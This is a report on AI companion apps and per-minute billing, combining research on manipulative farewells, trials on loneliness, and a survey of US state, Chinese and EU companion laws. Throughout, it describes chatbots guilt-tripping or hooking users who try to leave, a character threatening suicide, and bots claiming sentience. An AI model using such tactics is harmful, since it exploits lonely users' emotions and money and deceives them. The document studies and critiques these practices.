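Needy and coercive replies to a goodbye made people much more inclined to drop the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out line had no significant effect on any of these, although it prolonged conversations the most. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting such manipulation. But participants in his own study rated the fear-of-missing-out line as more manipulative than the neutral one, which suggests that they detect it to some extent but did not mind enough to say they would leave. The 2026 abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, so warning users about the trick might weaken it.

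At a dollar a minute, the 82 extra seconds are worth $1.36 before costs. If the customer's future calls are worth $50 in profit, the company comes out ahead unless the delay lowers her chance of returning by 2.7 percentage points. The emotional-neglect line adds only 26 seconds, or 43 cents, and a fall of less than one percentage point would cancel that gain. Since this line raised the stated intention to leave by 24 points on the scale, a company that cares about repeat business should avoid it even if only a few of those people mean what they say. The comparison may make the fear-of-missing-out line look better than it is, because the neutral farewell in the third experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", and a warmer one might have made people more willing to stay with the app.

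### Farewells with real users

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments independently, but Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in real relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When another tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character threatened suicide if she left. She said this scared her even though she knew the character was not a real person.

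Most attempts to prolong conversations were milder. A man using Grok told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which could have ended the conversation, but it asked him to describe the feeling in more detail. When another man left for school, his ChatGPT companion didn't try to keep him but asked to hear about his day that evening. A company that bills by the minute would make more money in the short term from the first reply. The second, which a considerate partner might also write, would suit a company that sells subscriptions.

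Chen and Hiniker recruited many of their participants through online communities and public posts about AI relationships, so people with dramatic stories may be over-represented. Their interviews show that these things happen outside a laboratory, but not how often.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest tended to last more than 50% longer. Romance may lengthen conversations, but people who already intend to talk for a long time may also be more likely to turn romantic.

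### Clinging without a meter

The five apps that used manipulative farewells earned their money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Companion apps can therefore try to keep users from leaving even when they don't charge by the minute, and ending per-minute billing would not end the practice.

Apps that show ads earn more when users stay longer, and typed chat costs so little that a subscription app can prolong conversations in the hope of renewals. But it may be that nobody at these companies decided how the chatbots should respond to goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the responses came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of how the models were built. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and some of these may refuse to let the user go because their creators wrote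 them that way, as with a jealous vampire.

Chai had the lowest rate of clinging replies among the five apps, even though its engineers had selected for replies that prolonged conversations. Their method gave lower scores to replies sent just before a user left. A simple account of incentives doesn't explain this result. Chai's system may have changed by 2025, or the replies that prolonged conversations may mostly have been better written. The researchers also reached Chai through a programming interface, so they may not have tested quite the same product that app users see.

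None of the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app, was manipulative, so a true rate above about 1.5% is unlikely. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. It is unclear whether the charter explains the result, because Flourish also differs from the other apps in other ways. It aims to improve mental health, so begging users to stay would look out of place, and it does not offer the same range of romantic and fictional characters. Flourish and Chai were also the only apps that the researchers tested through a programming interface.

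Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. Finding out whether ownership or pricing makes the difference would require comparing many apps, including wellness apps owned by ordinary companies and romantic apps run by public benefit corporations. Better still, one company could charge randomly chosen users by the minute and others by the month, let its usual testing process improve each version separately, and after six months compare how the two versions respond when users say goodbye.

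### Whether the added time helps

A clumsy attempt to keep users from leaving might be forgivable if extra time with a companion made them happier. De Freitas has also found that companions can make people feel less lonely. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review published on an app maker's website, reports that in short experiments a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

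That immediate relief has some value to a lonely person. But it was measured by comparing a session with no session, so we cannot tell from it whether a second half-hour adds anything to the first. The relief may also fade, and the results of longer trials are less encouraging.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester students. Some texted a randomly assigned fellow student, some chatted daily with a companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect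 on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later it had proved less habit-forming than the word games.

These trials assigned participants to activities at random, so they are good evidence that a daily chat does little for the average participant's loneliness over two or three weeks. They are weaker evidence about people who choose to use a companion, because those people may be lonelier or may enjoy it more.

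### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The most cited evidence on heavy use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

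People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how they started. But participants chose how much time to spend. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Fang herself cautioned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* against concluding that more use necessarily does harm. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole trial. This isn't evidence of a benefit, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the season could have caused the fall.

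The randomly assigned mode affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Over 28 days, the engaging voice added about 51 minutes compared with text, which would cost $51 at a dollar a minute. In the March 2025 version of the paper, voice users were also slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. That comparison could mislead because the voice itself changed how much time people spent, so it doesn't show the overall effect of giving someone a voice companion.

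### Wanting more and liking it less

A British trial comes closer to explaining why people might return to a companion that does not help them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

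At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. They had no discernible effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small difference.

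Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking". When they sorted participants by how both had changed, 23% wanted the AI more and liked it less than before. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. A company that judges its companion by retention would probably count these users as successes.

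At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They reported more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't say goodbye (66 points versus 36). If the same is true of commercial apps, manipulative farewells reach the most attached users, who are probably the least able to ignore them.

The strongest effects came from moderately relationship-seeking versions, because people found the warmest one off-putting. A company that tunes its companion through live tests would therefore probably settle on a pleasant version that is harder to object to than one that gushes.

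### A year of use, and two weeks without

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer, surveying 1,182 people and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them. People who kept up heavy use, treated the chatbots as companions or confided in them had somewhat lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person was also associated with lower well-being, and it accounted for most of the link between these kinds of chatbot use and well-being.

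Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start of the study and their well-being a year later. The follow-up survey measured well-being, time with people and current chatbot use at the same time, so it cannot show whether chatbots replaced time with friends or people who had lost touch with friends turned to chatbots. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return.

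*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for fourteen days became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, and the reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some asked other people for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. This is evidence that AI use can increase loneliness, but 84% of the participants used it mainly for productivity, and a lonely person who gave up her only confidant for two weeks might react very differently.

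None of these trials randomly varied how many minutes people spent with a companion they had chosen themselves, so they don't directly test whether extra minutes help the people who buy them. A company could easily test this by gently ending conversations after 20 minutes for some volunteers, chosen at random, letting the others talk as long as they liked, and measuring both groups' loneliness after three months.

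So far, there is better evidence for a short conversation on a bad evening than for a long one every night. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. If lonelier people do talk more, they pay the most under per-minute billing.

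## What companion laws say about time and price

New York and California passed laws on AI companions in 2025, and nine more states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The laws mostly require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to respond properly when someone mentions suicide. Some newer laws also prohibit chatbots from using guilt or flattery to keep a child talking. But none of the companion laws in New York, California, Washington or Oregon requires a company to state what a minute of conversation costs. A company that lies about its price can still break general consumer-protection law, as the psychic lines allegedly did.

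### New York's notice every three hours

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition seems to require all three, so a company might escape the law by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted emotional questions. Users might then have shorter conversations, but the company would no longer have to give them any notice.

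Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell each user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues, but need not give the opening notice more than once a day. The notice does not have to mention the time, the cost or taking a break. Only the attorney general enforces the law, according to a legislative tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026).

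Few paid conversations last three hours, and the Miss Cleo companies cut callers off after one hour. The AI Jesus cost $1.99 a minute in April 2026. At that price, a user would owe $358.20 after three hours, when the second notice appears.

### California's break reminder

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, but it must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

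If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must always tell her that she is talking to an AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind her of this and suggest a break. A company that never asks users' ages will know of few minors, so it will rarely have to send these reminders. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

An early version of the law would have done more to limit prolonged conversations. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required a notice to adults every three hours. The engagement clause might have covered the methods Chai and Meta used to select their chatbots' replies,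 but a company could have objected that it also penalised any improvement that made a chatbot more enjoyable to talk to. The legislature left both requirements out of the final law.

### The first bans on prolonging

Washington, Oregon and New York have since passed laws that restrict how a chatbot can hold a minor's attention. All three take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Its eight examples include excessive praise meant to prolong use, statements that discourage breaks, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. The chatbot also cannot ask for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The bans apply if the company knows the user is a minor or directs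 the chatbot at minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) rates this law as more prescriptive than Oregon's or California's 2025 law.

When a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires it to provide a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against two ways of prolonging use. One is a system of rewards or affirmations aimed at "maximizing the time" the user spends with the companion. The other is an unsolicited message of distress, loneliness or abandonment when the user tries to end the conversation, or any other attempt to arouse the user's guilt or sympathy.

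Oregon's first ban concerns rewards that the user receives, while a reward model like Chai's scores the chatbot's possible replies. A company could therefore train its chatbot to maximise conversation length without breaking this provision, unless the resulting replies worked as rewards or affirmations. The ban also depends on the company's purpose, which an outsider could hardly prove without internal documents.

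The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, lists twelve "unsafe" features. Companies cannot offer minors a chatbot that flatters them, makes emotional appeals, asks unprompted questions about their feelings, or uses personal information they gave more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers almost any conversational chatbot, except those limited to tasks such as customer service.

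One of the twelve features directly concerns engagement, but it covers only replies that "optimize user engagement" and override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company that doubled the length of every call but left its guardrails intact would not seem to violate this clause.

The bans cover some of the farewell tactics in the Harvard experiments more clearly than others. The most effective line, the hint at "one more thing", contains no distress or appeal for sympathy, so it probably falls outside Oregon's farewell ban. A Washington court might treat it as a statement designed to discourage breaks, or add it to the law's non-exhaustive list of techniques. The clearest prohibitions cover guilt and neediness, which kept people in the conversation for less time. All the participants were adults, whom these bans protect only indirectly, if at all.

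### California's time limits for children

California tightened its rules on AI companions on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use a companion must limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked to the child's.

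The daily limit covers all companions that one company controls, but a child who reaches it can open another company's app. Push notifications are also off by default. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or presenting a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship.

California's limits apply to time, not spending, unlike Britain's £40 limit on a call. At $1.99 a minute, a child could still spend $119.40 in one session and $238.80 in a day.

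A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so adults may face the same time limits as children. The company can change the default settings only for users it knows to be adults. This gives it a financial reason to check ages, since adults who pay by the minute can spend more without a two-hour limit.

California law seems to leave companies with no duty to remind minors to take breaks in the first half of 2027. The new law deletes the old law's three-hour reminder for known minors and sets no later date for that deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new limits don't begin until July.

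A child will also find it harder to recover small sums. At present, a child injured by a missed reminder can claim at least $1,000, but under the new law a child who claims financial harm must have lost more than $1,000. The new law requires independent safety audits, but until 2032 it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Chai, which reports revenue of over $100 million, could be exempt, as could most small companies that sell companions by the minute.

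### The laws compared

| What the law could regulate | New York and California, December 2026 | Washington, Oregon and New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before a session | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Running cost during a session | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Session length | Notice every three hours for all users in New York; break reminder every three hours for known minors in California | Washington: notice every three hours for adults, every hour for minors. Oregon: break reminder every three hours for minors | One hour per session and two hours a day for children |
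| Spending | No limit | No limit; Washington restricts emotional sales pitches to minors | No limit; similar restriction on sales pitches to children |
| Prolonging tactics | No specific ban | Bans for minors | Bans for children |
| Other protection for minors | California restricts sexual content | All three restrict sexual content; New York requires age checks | Safety assessments, parental controls and, later, audits |
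| Refunds | No automatic right; California users can sue for losses | No automatic right; New York's attorney general can seek repayment | No automatic right; children can sue for losses above $1,000 |

New York's 2025 notice rule continues alongside its new law. The states also differ in who can sue. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, only users can enforce Oregon's law, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. New York's new law relies on the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and repayment of customers' money. A $1,000 minimum makes it worthwhile for someone who has lost $79.60 to sue, but an attorney general would probably act only if many customers had the same complaint.

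### A 40-minute call at $1.99 a minute

Suppose an adult talks to an AI companion for 40 minutes at $1.99 a minute and owes $79.60.

If she is in New York in December 2026 and the product meets the three-part definition, the company must tell her at the start that she is not talking to a human. The next notice would be due 140 minutes after she hung up. In California, the company might not have to notify her during the call, because someone who has chosen a product advertised as an AI Jesus is unlikely to mistake it for a person. California might require notice for an AI twin of a living commentator that has a moving face and a copied voice.

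Neither state's companion law forbids the companion from begging her at minute 38 to stay on the call. She could argue under general consumer law that the plea was deceptive or unfair, but she would have to show more than that it prolonged the call. If she stays ten more minutes, she pays another $19.90. None of the companion laws entitles her to a running total, a spending limit or a refund.

A 15-year-old receives more protection, but mostly from 2027:

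- **California in December 2026.** If the company knows her age, it must tell her that the companion is an AI. The call ends long before the three-hour reminder.
- **Washington from January 2027.** She receives a notice at the start, but the next would come after an hour, at $119.40. The companion cannot respond to her goodbye with simulated loneliness or guilt.
- **Oregon from January 2027.** The company must take similar precautions against a needy farewell, if it has reason to believe she is a minor. The call is too short for a break reminder.
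- **New York from January 2027.** The company might not be able to sell her the call at all. Its companion cannot suggest that it is a living person or character, or that it has a personal relationship with her or authority over her. An AI Jesus that speaks in the first person and offers guidance would have difficulty meeting those conditions.
- **California from July 2027.** She can make the call, and two more like it that day, before reaching the two-hour limit.

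In California, she would need to make 13 such calls before her spending passed the $1,000 threshold for a claim. Even then, she would have to show that a violation of the law caused the loss, and a long but uneventful conversation would not be enough to show that.

### China and the European Union

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with four other central departments. The rules cover services that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the requirements.

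China's draft rules of December 2025 were more specific about time and leaving. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that companies would have had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A 40-minute call would end before that prompt appeared. Emotional companion services would also have had to make leaving easy and avoid designs that trapped users. These draft duties covered users generally, whereas the American bans on replies that discourage users from leaving apply to minors. The final wording of the Chinese rules may differ.

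The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions. Its AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025, including those used on adults, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone talking for ten minutes longer than they wanted would probably not meet that threshold, but doing so often enough to use up their savings might.

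The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and dark patterns (designs that lead users into choices they did not intend). It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so the act could not have protected companion users in December 2026.

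### The FTC's inquiry and the states' lawsuit

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The answers could show whether a company rewards its staff or its models for longer conversations, which is usually hard for outsiders to learn.

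The FTC conducted its companion inquiry under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The companion inquiry also focused on large companies that earn mostly from subscriptions and advertising, so it may reveal little about sellers such as Just Like Me.

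Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their existing consumer-protection laws. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that they accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults. If the states win, courts might apply the same laws to companies that sell AI companions, including on behalf of adults. But the case concerns a general chatbot that users do not pay for by the minute, and a ruling about safety might not help someone with a large bill.

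### Whether Washington could override the states

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a national one. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that some federal proposals would also restrict chatbots, but Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds including free speech and interference with interstate commerce. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress and cannot cancel a state law by itself. The threat of a lawsuit or lost federal funding may still make some legislatures hesitate to pass such laws.

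The same order called for officials to draft a national law that would override many state AI rules but leave child-safety laws alone. If Congress adopted that approach, the bans on manipulating minors would have a good chance of surviving, but a state law requiring companies to show adults a running total of their charges might not.

### Vague words

Companies object that they cannot tell what some of the new laws prohibit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke also found "ambiguous and undefined terms" in the Oregon bill, but reported that nobody publicly testified against it.

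The objection is strongest against New York's ban on flattery. A chatbot that tells a child her essay is good may be flattering her or correctly judging the essay. California's version is easier to apply because it bans only praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context, though people will still disagree about particular replies. New York's attorney general can issue regulations to clarify the state's law, but it takes effect only about two months after its signing.

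The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) make a similar complaint about their country's rules in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They argue that the final measures need better definitions of key concepts and of the companies they regulate, and that regulators should consider a user's mental state when deciding who needs special protection. That might help a lonely adult, but a company would first have to learn a good deal about her mental health, and it could also use that information to sell her more minutes.

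Rules about farewells are less vague than rules about flattery, because a user's goodbye marks when the duty begins. Time limits and price notices are even clearer, because a court can check, without interpreting the companion's replies, whether a session passed one hour or whether the screen showed $1.99.

### Free speech

A law that forbids a chatbot to express affection regulates the content of a conversation, which makes it vulnerable to a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Companies can argue that they have a right to design what their characters say, and users can argue that they have a right to hear it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a related concern about a California social media law signed on the same day as the chatbot limits. The group thinks the law would cut young people off from essential information, according to Lecher (2026)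 in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

California's legislators tried to avoid that problem by letting children keep using chatbots and expressly allowing information about abuse, neglect and bullying. OpenAI supported the law for preserving "continued access to useful AI tools". Its support does not settle the constitutional question, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small competitor.

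Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI declined to treat them as speech at that early stage of the case. A law requiring a price notice would be easier to defend in court either way. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements, American courts have usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The state companion laws regulate chatbots' replies but do not address price.

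### Adults' freedom to choose

Another objection is that adults should decide for themselves how long to talk and how much to spend. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a Chinese comparison of the US and Chinese approaches, Xin (2026) finds this view behind the 2025 laws in New York and California, which let users shape the relationship and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin contrasts these laws with China's draft, which treated users as vulnerable and sought to influence how companies designed the relationship.

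The American laws of 2026 have moved closer to the Chinese approach for minors but have mostly left adults alone. A strict limit on adults would stop some conversations that people had knowingly chosen to buy, including some that made a bad evening easier. But respect for an adult's choice is a poor reason to let a companion simulate distress when a user has chosen to leave, or to hide the running cost. A user who can see that she has spent $79.60 after 40 minutes can better decide whether to continue.
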